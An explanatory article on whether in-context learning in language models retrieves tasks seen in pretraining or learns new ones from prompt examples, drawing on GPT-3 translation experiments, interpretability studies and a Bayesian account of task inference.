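# In-context learning as retrieval of tasks and patterns seen in pretraining

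## How examples in a prompt get a language model to do a task

In-context learning occurs when a language model gets better at a task because of material in its prompt, without any change to its internal settings. For example, a user who wants an English phrase put into French can type two other English phrases with their translations, then add the new phrase, and the model will supply its translation. The improvement lasts only while the examples are in the prompt. The practice became widely known in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, and researchers have disagreed since then about what the examples do. On the retrieval view, the examples select something the model learned during its original training and do not teach it anything. On the rival view, the model works out from the examples how to do something that it did not learn in training.

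### Predicting the next token

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Given "so long and thanks for", it assigns a probability to each possible next word, high for "all" and low for "of". To produce text, the system picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The units are actually tokens, which are words or parts of words. A large language model does the calculation with a neural network whose behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on over 15 trillion tokens.

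In pretraining, the first training stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large collection of text, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Predicting well requires a lot of knowledge, since the text will include sentences such as "The square root of 4 is 2" and others that name the author of *A Room of One's Own*. Nobody sorts the text by task, but much of it consists of tasks that somebody has already done, such as pages of frequently asked questions with their answers.

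This explains why a system that only continues text can do useful work when a user gives it a prompt, the text to be continued. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a prompt that asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". Answers tend to follow questions in the training text, so "Charles" is a probable next word, and "Darwin" is a probable word after "Charles".

A base model is a model that has had only pretraining. Most people encounter instruction-tuned models, which developers make by training a base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Some developers publish both. The smaller size of Ai2's *Olmo 3* comes in a base version, an "instruct" version for chat and a "think" version for complex reasoning. The effect of examples is easier to study in base models, because developers have deliberately trained instruction-tuned models on many tasks, and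 a researcher must first find out whether the test task was one of them. Researchers also still compare base models using tasks with examples in the prompt, according to spring 2026 lecture slides by Princeton NLP, a university research group.

The worked examples in a prompt are called demonstrations. Each pairs an input with its output. Jurafsky and Martin call a prompt with a few demonstrations few-shot and a prompt with none zero-shot. For example, "Translate English to French: goodbye" is zero-shot, while "hello->bonjour, thank you->merci, goodbye->" is few-shot and contains no mention of translation.

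### One prompt and two readings of it

The following few-shot prompt is complete as it stands:

> 1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2026) includes a prompt with two addition demonstrations whose answers are each one too high, 5 instead of 4 and 20 instead of 19. If the last sum follows the same pattern, its answer is 12 instead of 11. The base version of Meta's LLaMA 3 70B returns 12.

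Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, use a similar prompt, "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=?", and specify in advance that a model following normal arithmetic will answer 6, while a model that has picked up the extra step of adding 1 will answer 7. In the longer prompt, an answer of 11 would likewise mean that the demonstrations had made no difference. An answer of 12 shows that they made a difference, but not what kind.

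Suppose first that the model uses the examples in a prompt to select a pattern it learned in pretraining. Its pretraining text contained many sums and many places where a number goes up by one, so both operations were available before the prompt. After "1 + 3 =" the most probable next token is 4, but the prompt continues with 5, which is evidence against plain addition. The answer in the second example is also one more than the sum. By the time the model reaches "8 + 3 =", the pattern "add, then add one" fits the preceding text better than any other familiar pattern, so the model answers 12.

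If the model instead learns the rule from the prompt, it needs no stored pattern of this kind. It computes each sum, compares it with the answer in the prompt, finds a difference of one in both cases and applies that difference to the new sum. Pretraining supplied a general method for finding rules, which should also work for rules that hardly anybody has written down. For example, if the prompt gave "1 + 3 = 41; 7 + 12 = 56", where the hidden step is to add 37, the model should complete "8 + 3 =" with 48.

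Pretraining matters on both readings, because two demonstrations do not determine a rule. If the two numbers are a and b, the formula 4a − b + 4 also turns 1 and 3 into 5, and 7 and 12 into 20, but it turns 8 and 3 into 33. Infinitely many other formulas fit the demonstrations as well. A model that answers 12 must be biased towards a + b + 1 over all of them, and that bias cannot come from the two demonstrations, so it must come from prior training. The two readings differ on whether that training supplied the task or only the means of working it out.

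A task may also combine familiar parts in a new way. Pretraining data surely includes adding two numbers and adding one to a number, but the two steps in sequence, written with an ordinary equals sign, may be rare or absent. Whether such a combination counts as a known task depends on how finely one divides tasks, and the two readings cannot be told apart until researchers agree on that division.

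### How the GPT-3 paper framed the matter

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) presented the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and gave the field much of its vocabulary. At the time, researchers usually adapted a pretrained model to a task by fine-tuning, which changes the weights through further training on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues left the weights unchanged and varied the prompt. In the few-shot setting, they included as many demonstrations as fit in the model's context window, typically 10 to 100. In the one-shot setting, they gave a description of the task and a single demonstration, and in the zero-shot setting, only the description. They noted that the zero-shot setting can be unfairly hard, since even a person asked for a table of world records in the 200 metres may not know which columns to include. One demonstration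 would show them, so demonstrations can help in ways that have little to do with teaching a skill.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes pretraining and the later use of the model together as meta-learning, roughly learning how to learn, with an outer and an inner loop. In the outer loop, pretraining, the model acquires a broad set of skills and abilities to recognize patterns. In the inner loop, which the paper calls "in-context learning", the trained model applies those abilities to what a single text contains so far. The paper says the model uses them "to rapidly adapt to or recognize the desired task", and a footnote adds that its terms are neutral on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognizes patterns from training.

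Brown and colleagues returned to the point in their discussion of limitations, where they listed it as an open uncertainty and proposed a spectrum. At one end, the training text contains demonstrations just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognizes a task it has seen in a different format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as answering questions. At the far end, it learns an entirely new skill. They expected GPT-3's position to vary from task to task. They thought translation must come from pretraining, which seems hard to dispute, since a few dozen sentence pairs are too few to teach a model French. They thought unscrambling the letters of a word, or using an invented word after reading its definition, was more like new learning, partly because such artificial tasks are unlikely to occur in the training text, but they conceded that they could not be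 certain. This is a large concession, because the training run covered 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web.

Within a year of the GPT-3 paper, Reynolds and McDonell objected to the word "learners" in its title. They argued in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) that a few-shot prompt mainly locates a task the model has already learned, which they called "task location".

Part of the disagreement is about the word "learning". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says that a model in use does not learn in the conventional machine-learning sense, because its parameters are frozen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the process learning but not training, because the model gets its answer from the examples provided. In an interview for The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context*, the researcher Sewon Min said that if learning means gaining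 an intrinsic ability that was not there before, it has to involve gradient updates, the small changes that training makes to the weights. This usage is coherent, but it makes the retrieval view true by definition, so no experiment could count for or against it. The question is empirical only if "learning" means something that could happen in a model with fixed weights, such as applying, for as long as the prompt lasts, a rule that pretraining did not provide.

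### Instructions, role-play and number series

Demonstrations are only one kind of material that changes what a model does next. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much wider definition of in-context learning as the ability, acquired from training across many sequences, to use earlier parts of a sequence to support later predictions or decisions in it. According to the paper, a collection of sequences should produce some such ability if the best possible predictor with access to everything so far makes smaller errors on average than the best possible predictor with only the current item and its position. In that case context improves prediction, and a model trained on these sequences will tend to learn to use it.

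In-context learning, broadly defined, includes following an instruction, playing a role (as when a prompt introduces the next line as the work of a masterful French translator), and continuing a series of measurements that has a steady trend and a seasonal swing. It also includes interpreting pronouns. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", only the rest of the sentence shows what "it" refers to. Few-shot prompting is a fairly narrow case, in which every input has the same relation to its output. *Nested Learning* (2025) also uses "in-context learning" in its most general sense, for a model's ability to adapt to and learn from a given context.

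Only some cases in the wider range look like pure selection. The words "masterful French translator" contain no information about French, so any ability they improve must already have been in the model. But when a prompt defines an invented word and includes questions that use it, the model can get the definition only from the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues expect most readers to agree that a model has learned something if it answers such questions correctly. A defender of retrieval could reply that the model learned during pretraining how to look up a definition a few lines back, and is only applying that routine to a new word.

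### Recognizing a task and learning one

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates two abilities that ordinary few-shot prompts mix together.

In task recognition, a model identifies a known task from the example inputs and the set of labels, without using the pairing between them. Film reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" are enough to suggest that the task is to judge sentiment, and the model can then label a new review using what it learned in pretraining.

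In task learning, the model learns from the demonstrations an input-label mapping that was not in its pretraining data. The demonstrations have to pair inputs with the correct labels, because the model can learn the mapping only from them.

Pan and colleagues state the first idea as an equation. Write x for the new input, y for a possible answer, and xᵢ and yᵢ for the inputs and labels of the demonstrations. When only task recognition is at work,

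p(y | x, pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ)) = p(y | x, inputs {xᵢ}, labels {yᵢ}).

The probability of each answer is the same whether the model is given the demonstrations as input-label pairs or is given the inputs and labels unpaired. Shuffling the labels among the reviews would therefore not change the model's predictions.

The modified-addition prompt fits neither definition neatly. The extra one is visible only when each sum is compared with its own answer, so a model that returns 12 has almost certainly used the pairing. This rules out task recognition in the strict sense but not retrieval, because the model could use the pairs to identify a familiar rule without learning a new one. Pan and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that a model might handle an apparently new mapping by matching it to concepts from pretraining, and that one could regard this as an advanced form of task recognition.

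A correct answer to a single prompt therefore can't show whether the model selected a task it had learned in pretraining or learned the task from the demonstrations, and neither can proof that it used the demonstrations. The two accounts do make different predictions about which tasks a model can do. If the model is selecting, its success should depend on what the pretraining text contained, and it should fail on a rule foreign to that text however many demonstrations the prompt contains. If it is learning, it should be able to follow unfamiliar rules, and more demonstrations should let it follow rules that are even less familiar. Both predictions are hard to test, because nobody can list every task that occurs in trillions of tokens, and because a model may fail on a new rule simply because it is a weak learner.

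## The argument that examples point to a task the model already knows

GPT-3 usually did better when its prompt contained more demonstrations, and its zero-shot scores were often less than half of its scores with many demonstrations. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell disputed the common interpretation that the model learned from the demonstrations as it ran.

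Reynolds and McDonell argue from two premises. The first is that a few sentence pairs cannot teach a language, since the next sentence will have words and verb forms that appear in none of them. The second is that a prompt with no examples can do as well as one with several, so whatever examples contribute can also come from something else. They conclude that the main function of examples is "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks", although examples also make the model more likely to follow the prompt's format. They say only that GPT-3 is "often" not learning the task from its prompt.

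### The French-English scores

Reynolds and McDonell tested the second premise by having GPT-3 translate a standard set of French news sentences from 2014 into English. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many of the output's short word sequences, usually of one to four words, also occur in a human translation. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes output that is too short. A correct translation loses points if its wording differs from the human one, and output in the wrong language scores close to zero.

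The GPT-3 paper changed both the number of examples and the wording of the prompt between its zero-shot and few-shot tests. Bawden and Yvon (2023) point out in *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* that its zero-shot prompt was a wordy question, while its few-shot prompt was much more compact. Reynolds and McDonell reran these standard prompts and added two of their own. The "simple colon" prompt has "French:" and the sentence on one line and "English:" on the next. The "master translator" prompt presents the next line as the work of a masterful French translator. They used two models, which they believed were the 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameter versions of GPT-3.

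| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard zero-shot, published by Brown and colleagues | 15.5 | 22.4 |
| Standard one-shot, published | 31.6 | 31.4 |
| Standard 64-shot, published | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| Standard zero-shot, rerun | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Standard one-shot, rerun | 21.8 | 24.1 |
| Standard 10-shot, rerun | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Simple colon zero-shot | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Simple colon one-shot | 18.0 | 27.6 |
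| Simple colon 10-shot | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Master translator zero-shot | 26.5 | 32.9 |

On the larger model, the colon prompt with no examples beats the standard prompt with ten examples by more than five points. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt raises its score by only 0.1, which is probably the best evidence in the table for task location. The main result does not hold on the smaller model, where the colon prompt with no examples scores 23.5 and the standard 10-shot prompt scores 25.1. The master translator prompt scores slightly higher than both.

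The published 64-shot scores are higher than every zero-shot score in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun the 64-shot test because of limits on OpenAI's service, and their one-shot reruns scored seven to ten points below the published figures. So it is unclear how the colon prompt would compare with 64 examples under the same conditions.

Adding a single example to the colon prompt lowered its score by more than five points on both models. Reynolds and McDonell examined the output and found that GPT-3 had often continued the example as if it and the new sentence belonged to one story, which they call semantic contamination. This is some evidence against the view that each sentence pair teaches the model a little more translation, but a learner can also be misled by its first example.

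### Three ways to specify a task

If examples only locate a task, other kinds of prompt should be able to locate it too. Reynolds and McDonell describe three ways of doing so.

The most direct way to specify a task is to name it, either with a word such as "translate" or with a longer description, such as a request to rephrase a paragraph for a second-grader. A prompt that only labels its lines "French:" and "English:" also belongs here, because the labels imply translation without mentioning it. A name can be compact. "Translate French to English" covers every possible French phrase, not just the ones a list of demonstrations would include.

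A user can also demonstrate the task. They argue that this works because ordinary text often repeats one operation on different inputs, and GPT-3 learned to continue such repetitions even when nothing else in the prompt explains them. They recommend demonstrations for tasks that need an unusual answer format or are hard to describe in words.

The remaining way is to invoke a familiar character or situation. Someone who wants a certain kind of answer to a moral question can ask what Gandhi or Ayn Rand would say, instead of listing criteria. Someone who wants simple explanations and quick correction can write the prompt as a dialogue between a teacher and a student.

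All three restrict how the text can continue. A base model's probabilities cover how anybody might continue the prompt, in any context where it could plausibly occur, rather than how one particular person would. Reynolds and McDonell give the example of a prompt with "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. The most common failure is a second French sentence, because nothing in the prompt shows that the passage for translation has ended. A line break or quotation marks around the French make an English continuation more likely, but more French could still follow. After a line that begins with "English:", hardly any reasonable continuation is in French. In their view, a good prompt is consistent with the continuation the user wants and inconsistent with unwanted ones.

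This also explains why more examples could help without the model learning anything new. After one pair of sentences, the text could still turn into a story, but after 64 unrelated pairs, almost the only plausible continuation is another translation. Rising scores alone are therefore not evidence of learning. But the rise should level off once nearly every output is a translation, unless further examples specify a finer detail, such as the style of news reports.

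### What equal scores can show

Two prompts can get nearly the same score for different reasons. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B 1,319 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The model made 183 errors with no examples and 182 with eight, but only 91 of the errors were on the same problems. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference in which problems it got wrong to incidental effects of the examples on the model's internal activity, not to a change in ability. They may be right, but the totals alone don't show that half of the errors changed.

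In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) used function vectors, a technique that other researchers had developed for demonstrations. The researcher records the outputs of a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, while the model performs a task such as matching countries to capitals. The researcher then averages and sums these outputs to form a vector. Adding this vector to the model's activity on a different prompt can make the model perform the same task. Davidson and colleagues extracted one vector from demonstrations and another from written instructions, and compared the 20 most important heads for each. The two sets shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models.

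Instructions and demonstrations thus mostly engage different parts of the network, even when they produce the same answers. In most of the models, adding both vectors also worked better than adding either one, though adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well. These results undermine the inference that prompts with equal scores work by the same mechanism. They are still compatible with task location, because instructions and demonstrations could activate the same stored ability in different ways. It is also easier to explain how a single vector could trigger a task if the model could already perform it.

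The choice of task is a larger weakness. Reynolds and McDonell studied only translation, for lack of time and money. They say that simple changes of format improved many of GPT-3's other poor zero-shot results, especially in question answering, but they give no scores. Pretraining text contains French, English and translations between them, so their first premise is almost certainly true of this task. The translation results don't show whether it is also true of an arbitrary labelling rule that ten examples could fully convey. A language absent from the pretraining text would be a much harder test.

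### Counting outputs that are not translations

An average BLEU score also mixes poor translations with output that does not attempt a translation. Reynolds and McDonell saw many such failures with OpenAI's zero-shot prompt. GPT-3 would continue with another French sentence, or print blanks and underscores as if for a student to fill in. Suppose a model's translations score about 33 BLEU with or without examples, but without examples it produces a translation only 60 per cent of the time. Its zero-shot score would be near 20. The 13 points gained by adding examples would come from producing translations more often, but could easily be mistaken for an improvement in the model's ability to translate.

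They proposed removing the non-attempts and comparing the scores again. If the examples only locate the task, the zero-shot and 64-shot scores should become more similar or even equal. They also expected one-shot prompts to do much worse than both, because of contamination. Nobody appears to have run this test on GPT-3, but two studies of other models come close to it.

Bawden and Yvon used the same French-English news sentences with BLOOM, an open multilingual model, and a prompt much like the colon prompt. BLOOM often produced a good translation and then also translated the sentence into Spanish, German and Italian. Bawden and Yvon cut everything after the first translation and rescored the shortened outputs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, gave the colon prompt to LLaMA2-7B and computed a separate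 score for the outputs that were in the right language and did not repeat endlessly.

| Model and direction | Zero-shot and one-shot, all output | Gap | Zero-shot and one-shot, after correction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, French to English | 15.5 and 34.6 | 19.1 | 37.2 and 38.2 | 1.0 |
| BLOOM, English to French | 14.9 and 27.8 | 12.9 | 32.2 and 36.3 | 4.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B, English to German | 12.61 and 24.97 | 12.36 | 21.86 and 25.86 | 4.00 |
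| LLaMA2-7B, English to Chinese | 16.34 and 27.78 | 11.44 | 25.29 and 29.47 | 4.18 |

Most of the apparent benefit of an example disappears in all four cases, as task location predicts. The second prediction fails because one-shot prompts still outperform zero-shot prompts after the correction.

Neither study is exactly the proposed test. Bawden and Yvon shortened outputs but did not remove any, so their corrected English-to-French scores still include outputs in the wrong language. There were 189 of these among the 3,003 zero-shot outputs and 44 among the one-shot outputs, a difference that could account for part of the remaining gap. In the LLaMA2 study, about 45 per cent of the zero-shot outputs for English to German were in the wrong language, so the corrected zero-shot score covers little more than half of the sentences, while the one-shot score covers nearly all of them. If the model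 is more likely to attempt a German translation when the sentence is easy, the true gap is larger than four points. A fair comparison would use only the sentences that the model attempted to translate under both prompts.

The correction also has less effect on other texts. On the Flores-101 sentence collection, Bawden and Yvon found that BLOOM's corrected English-to-French score was 26.9 with no examples and 49.3 with one. They did not count wrong-language outputs for that collection, so the cause of the gap is unknown.

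*A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023) reports that LLaMA-2-13B, when asked to translate out of English, often did not attempt the translation and just continued in English. Writing the prompt in the target language reduced the problem about as much as adding examples did. A prompt written in German, for example, contains no sentence pairs to learn from, so in this case the examples seem to have done little that a better-chosen prompt could not do.

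### Where in the network the model identifies the task

In *Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (NeurIPS 2024), Sia, Mueller and Duh asked at what point a model stops needing its examples. These models process a prompt in a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers blocked attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards, measured how well the model still performed, and repeated this for every layer. If the model still translates well when the block starts at layer 15, the earlier layers must already have extracted what it needs from the examples.

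Sia and colleagues gave the models five examples, marking each input with "Q:" and each output with "A:" so the markers would not reveal the task. When translating between English and French, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, no longer needed the examples after roughly layer 13 to 16. They call this the task recognition point. The model's score rose from almost nothing to almost its maximum within a few layers. GPT-Neo, an older open model, reached the recognition point at about layer 25 of 32. Varying the number of examples in two of the models made little difference to where the score levelled off. StarCoder2-7B, a programming model, showed a similar pattern when writing short Python programs, with the recognition point at about layers 20 to 23. Llama 2, which was poor at this task, improved only gradually.

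The experiment leaves open the possibility that the model learned something from the examples. Sia and colleagues started from the view that in-context learning is task recognition, and they chose two tasks that a model is unlikely to learn from a prompt. A model could also work out a new rule from its examples by layer 15 and apply it in the later layers.

In a preliminary test, they found that the labels "English:" and "French:" were enough for Llama 3.1 8B to translate with no instruction or examples, which supports the colon-prompt result on a newer model. They also trained a small addition to one layer at a time on 800 sentence pairs, too few to teach a language. Before this training, the model scored near zero because it kept writing in the source language. Afterwards it translated much better, and the training worked best in layers just before the recognition point. But GPT-Neo and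 a small version of BLOOM scored almost zero with an instruction and no examples, so the examples gave these weaker models something that a plain instruction did not.

### Whether examples still help when the instruction is clear

A user can usually tell an instruction-tuned model which task to do without giving examples. If examples mainly help a model locate a task it already knows, they should add little to a clear instruction.

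Cheng and colleagues found roughly this in school mathematics. They tested recent instruction-tuned models, including the Qwen2.5 series, with an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. Examples with worked solutions seemed to help at first, but the usual scoring program took the last number in the output as the answer and often missed the boxed one. When they corrected this, zero-shot prompts did as well as few-shot prompts or better in most settings. The examples had mainly taught the models to put the answer where the scoring program would read it, so this error resembles the non-attempts in translation. Replacing half of the tokens in the examples with "XXX" also usually made little difference.

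After the correction, examples still improved the reasoning of weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models, unlike older ones, learned many worked solutions in training. This fits the retrieval view for strong models, but it means that examples can give a weak model intermediate steps it fails to produce by itself.

*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) reports that examples can also help models that take audio as well as text to follow a format. One of them, Phi-4-Multimodal, followed explicit format instructions about 60 per cent of the time with no examples and almost 99 per cent of the time with one. Performance on the tasks themselves was mostly stable whatever the number of examples.

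Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort news articles into four categories and reply with only the category name. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both false positives and false negatives. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.53 with no examples to 0.86 with one. That example belonged to only one of the four categories, so it can hardly have taught the model to tell them apart. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 0.91 with no examples to 0.64 with two, and GPT-4o-mini improved slightly. The test used only 200 articles and one set of examples in a fixed order, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, tested five small models on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and also found that the effect of examples varied with the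 model and the data. A few representative examples worked as well as larger numbers, or better.

Examples can lower the accuracy of models trained to reason at length. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave such models correct worked solutions to similar problems. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 per cent, and three lowered it by up to 35 per cent. The models often treated the new problem as the one in the example and copied steps that did not apply. This resembles the semantic contamination that Reynolds and McDonell saw in GPT-3, and it occurred on a task the models could identify without examples.

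Examples also fail to help on some tasks that a model does badly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) includes a test in which GPT-5 predicted which of two research ideas would work better. At its highest reasoning setting, it was right 61.1 per cent of the time with no examples and 60.4 per cent with three. Much smaller models did better after further training on thousands of labelled pairs. The pairs evidently contained something to learn, but GPT-5 did not learn it from three examples, though it might have from hundreds.

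The clearest evidence on the other side is in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026). They assigned the names of fruits at random to the points of a grid and gave the model a long list of the fruits visited on a random walk between neighbouring points. A few pairs of fruits then illustrated the task, which was to move two steps in one direction. No short instruction could replace these pairs, because rotating the grid changes what "right" means. Earlier researchers had found that models did poorly at this. When Matsutani and colleagues put complete solved cases before the problem, each with the fruits in different places, accuracy rose in all three Qwen3 base models in their main test, on all five kinds of grid. It also rose when the solved cases used a differently shaped grid.

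The solved cases could not reveal the answer because the fruits had moved, and the model cannot have learned the new grid's layout in pretraining. Yet Matsutani and colleagues could read the layout from the model's internal activity equally well with and without solved cases. When they erased that information, the model's predictions worsened more if the prompt contained solved cases. The examples apparently led the model to make more use of a map it was already building, although they note that shortcuts, such as ruling out some of the fruits, also contributed to the gains. A defender of the retrieval view could reply, as with invented words, that the examples only selected a familiar routine. Whether such a routine counts as a task learned in pretraining depends on what it means for a task to have been in the pretraining text.

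## What it means for a task to have been seen in pretraining

The retrieval view becomes exact if one treats the task as something hidden that the model has to infer from its prompt. The best-known version comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. If one writes "task" where they write "concept", the model's answer is a weighted average over all the tasks it knows:

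p(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of p(answer | query, task) × p(task | prompt)

The query is the new input at the end of the prompt. Pretraining fixes p(answer | query, task), the probability the model would give each answer if it were certain of the task. The demonstrations affect only p(task | prompt), the probability of each task given the whole prompt, so they can change which task the model performs but not how well it performs that task.

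Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives the second term:

p(task | prompt) is proportional to p(task) × p(prompt | task)

Here p(task) is the prior, which reflects how common the task was in the pretraining text, and p(prompt | task) is the probability that somebody doing that task would produce this prompt.

### A worked example

*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses two easily confused tasks, naming a country's capital and naming its largest city. The pairs "Japan → Tokyo" and "France → Paris" fit both tasks, while "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" fit only the largest-city task.

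Suppose a user wants a model to name each country's largest city. This task has a prior of 0.1, and the alternative, naming the capital, has a prior of 0.9. Each demonstration is five times as likely under the intended task as under the alternative. The ratio is finite because people sometimes mistakenly write that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds in favor of the intended task by five.

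| Demonstrations | Odds of intended task to rival | Probability of intended task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 5 to 9 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 25 to 9 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 125 to 9 | 0.93 |

After one demonstration the model would still probably answer with a capital, and after three it would almost always answer with a largest city, though the two extra demonstrations would have taught it nothing new about cities. A pair such as "Japan → Tokyo" is equally likely under both tasks, so a hundred such pairs would leave the probability of the largest-city task at 0.1.

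A task with a prior of one in a million overtakes its rival after nine demonstrations, but a task with a prior of zero stays at zero however many the prompt contains, because five times zero is still zero. The tasks with priors above zero make up the pretraining support, and in the strict form of the retrieval view, in-context learning cannot reach beyond it. A researcher looking at trillions of tokens can hardly tell a one-in-a-million task from an absent one, even though the formula gives completely different results for the two.

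### Why predicting text would teach a model to infer tasks

Xie and colleagues argue that a base model learns to work out which task a prompt illustrates, without being explicitly trained to, because the sentences of a document usually share something, which they call a latent concept. A short biography, for example, tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that can identify a biography from its opening sentences will predict the later ones better. When a prompt pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian" and then gives Marie Curie's name, GPT-3 can infer the same concept and answer "Polish".

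Prompts don't look much like pretraining documents. A prompt might put "Mahatma Gandhi" right after "German", but in a biography "German" is usually followed by an occupation and hardly ever by another person's name. Each demonstration provides evidence about the concept, but the unusual transitions between demonstrations add noise. Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still infer the concept if the evidence is stronger than the noise. They assumed that the language model has learned the pretraining distribution perfectly and that each concept generates text through a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token at each one.

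The proof compares the intended concept with each rival using the ratio of the prompt's probability under the rival to its probability under the intended concept. Let r be the logarithm of this ratio divided by n, the number of demonstrations. After n demonstrations, the rival's weight relative to the intended concept has been multiplied by e^(nr). If r settles at a negative number for every rival as n grows without limit, the rivals' weights shrink toward zero and the model's predictions become the best possible. In the cities example, r is −ln 5, or about −1.6. Longer demonstrations help because they contain more tokens that distinguish the concepts, and the input tokens count as evidence along with the label.

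The theorem covers only prompts whose concept belongs to the family of concepts behind the pretraining text. To see what happens with other prompts, Xie and colleagues made an artificial pretraining set of 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, and LSTMs, an older type. Both became more accurate with more examples in the prompt and with longer examples. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. It also failed when the pretraining set had only one concept, which left nothing to infer, or when its token sequences were random.

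The strict retrieval view predicts the failure on new concepts. But training that only requires a model to tell five concepts apart puts little pressure on it to learn anything more general, so the result may not carry over to a model trained on the web. Even in this small setting, the theory can't explain a difference between architectures, because it considers only the pretraining distribution. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a 12-layer transformer and an LSTM predicted held-out pretraining text about equally well, yet on prompts with 64 examples the transformer was right 81 per cent of the time and the LSTM 96 per cent.

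Large language models may not follow the formula exactly either. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence from the same year that they violate the martingale property. Roughly, this property means that if a Bayesian predictor generates an extra example from its own predictions and adds it to the prompt, its predictions should stay the same on average. A model that violates this property is not doing strict Bayesian inference. It could still be selecting among known tasks by a cruder method, so the finding is stronger evidence against the formula than against retrieval.

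### Five things a model might retrieve

The formula works for almost any definition of a task, and people who say a model retrieves something can mean at least five different things.

The narrowest reading is that the model retrieves a memorized passage of training text that contains the query, then reproduces what came next. If so, it could answer a query correctly only when the answer was written out in the pretraining text. Models can translate newly written sentences, so this reading fails as a general account, though it may still be right about particular answers.

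A model could instead retrieve a common word pattern, such as the tendency of "superb" to appear in reviews that people call positive. These patterns apply to new sentences, so a model that retrieved them could label many more inputs correctly than one that retrieved only memorized passages. It would still fail where the usual association is misleading, for example by labeling a film described as "a superb cure for insomnia" as positive.

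The theorem of Xie and colleagues describes retrieval of a whole task, which Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) call task selection in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*. They define a task as a pair of probability distributions, one over inputs and one over outputs given an input, and say a model has observed a task if demonstrations of it occur in the pretraining data. Under task selection, the model may handle new inputs for a task it has observed, but it should do no better than guessing on a task it hasn't, even with a very long list of demonstrations.

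Li and colleagues also define a looser version in which the model retrieves several known tasks and chains them, with the output of one becoming the input of the next. If the first step turns an input into some intermediate text and the second turns that text into an answer, then

p(answer | input) = sum over intermediate texts of p(answer | intermediate) × p(intermediate | input)

If a model knows 1,000 tasks, there are a million ordered pairs of them and a billion triples. Suppose the routine "add the numbers, then add one" never appeared in its training text. A model that retrieves only whole tasks can't perform it, but a model that can combine two familiar steps can. Under the combination reading, the only tasks ruled out are those with a part that was missing from pretraining. Li and colleagues' own experiments support this reading over the whole-task one.

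On the broadest reading, the model retrieves a general procedure for learning from examples. For instance, it might have learned in pretraining how to fit a line to points, and the demonstrations would supply the points. This reading allows any rule the procedure can find, including adding 37 to every sum, so it rules out almost nothing. Even a failure is weak evidence against it. Li and colleagues note that nobody knows in advance which learning algorithm a model has acquired, so a defender can always reply that the model has one that is bad at this particular task. The reading also makes the same factual claims as the rival view, which is that the model learns the task from the prompt using abilities it acquired in pretraining.

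People discussing retrieval can adopt this last reading without noticing. Pan and colleagues allow for an "advanced form" of task recognition that covers both matching demonstrations to familiar concepts and implicit gradient descent, in which processing the demonstrations has the same effect on the output as a small round of training on them would. If implicit gradient descent counts as recognition, it is hard to think of a result that would count as learning.

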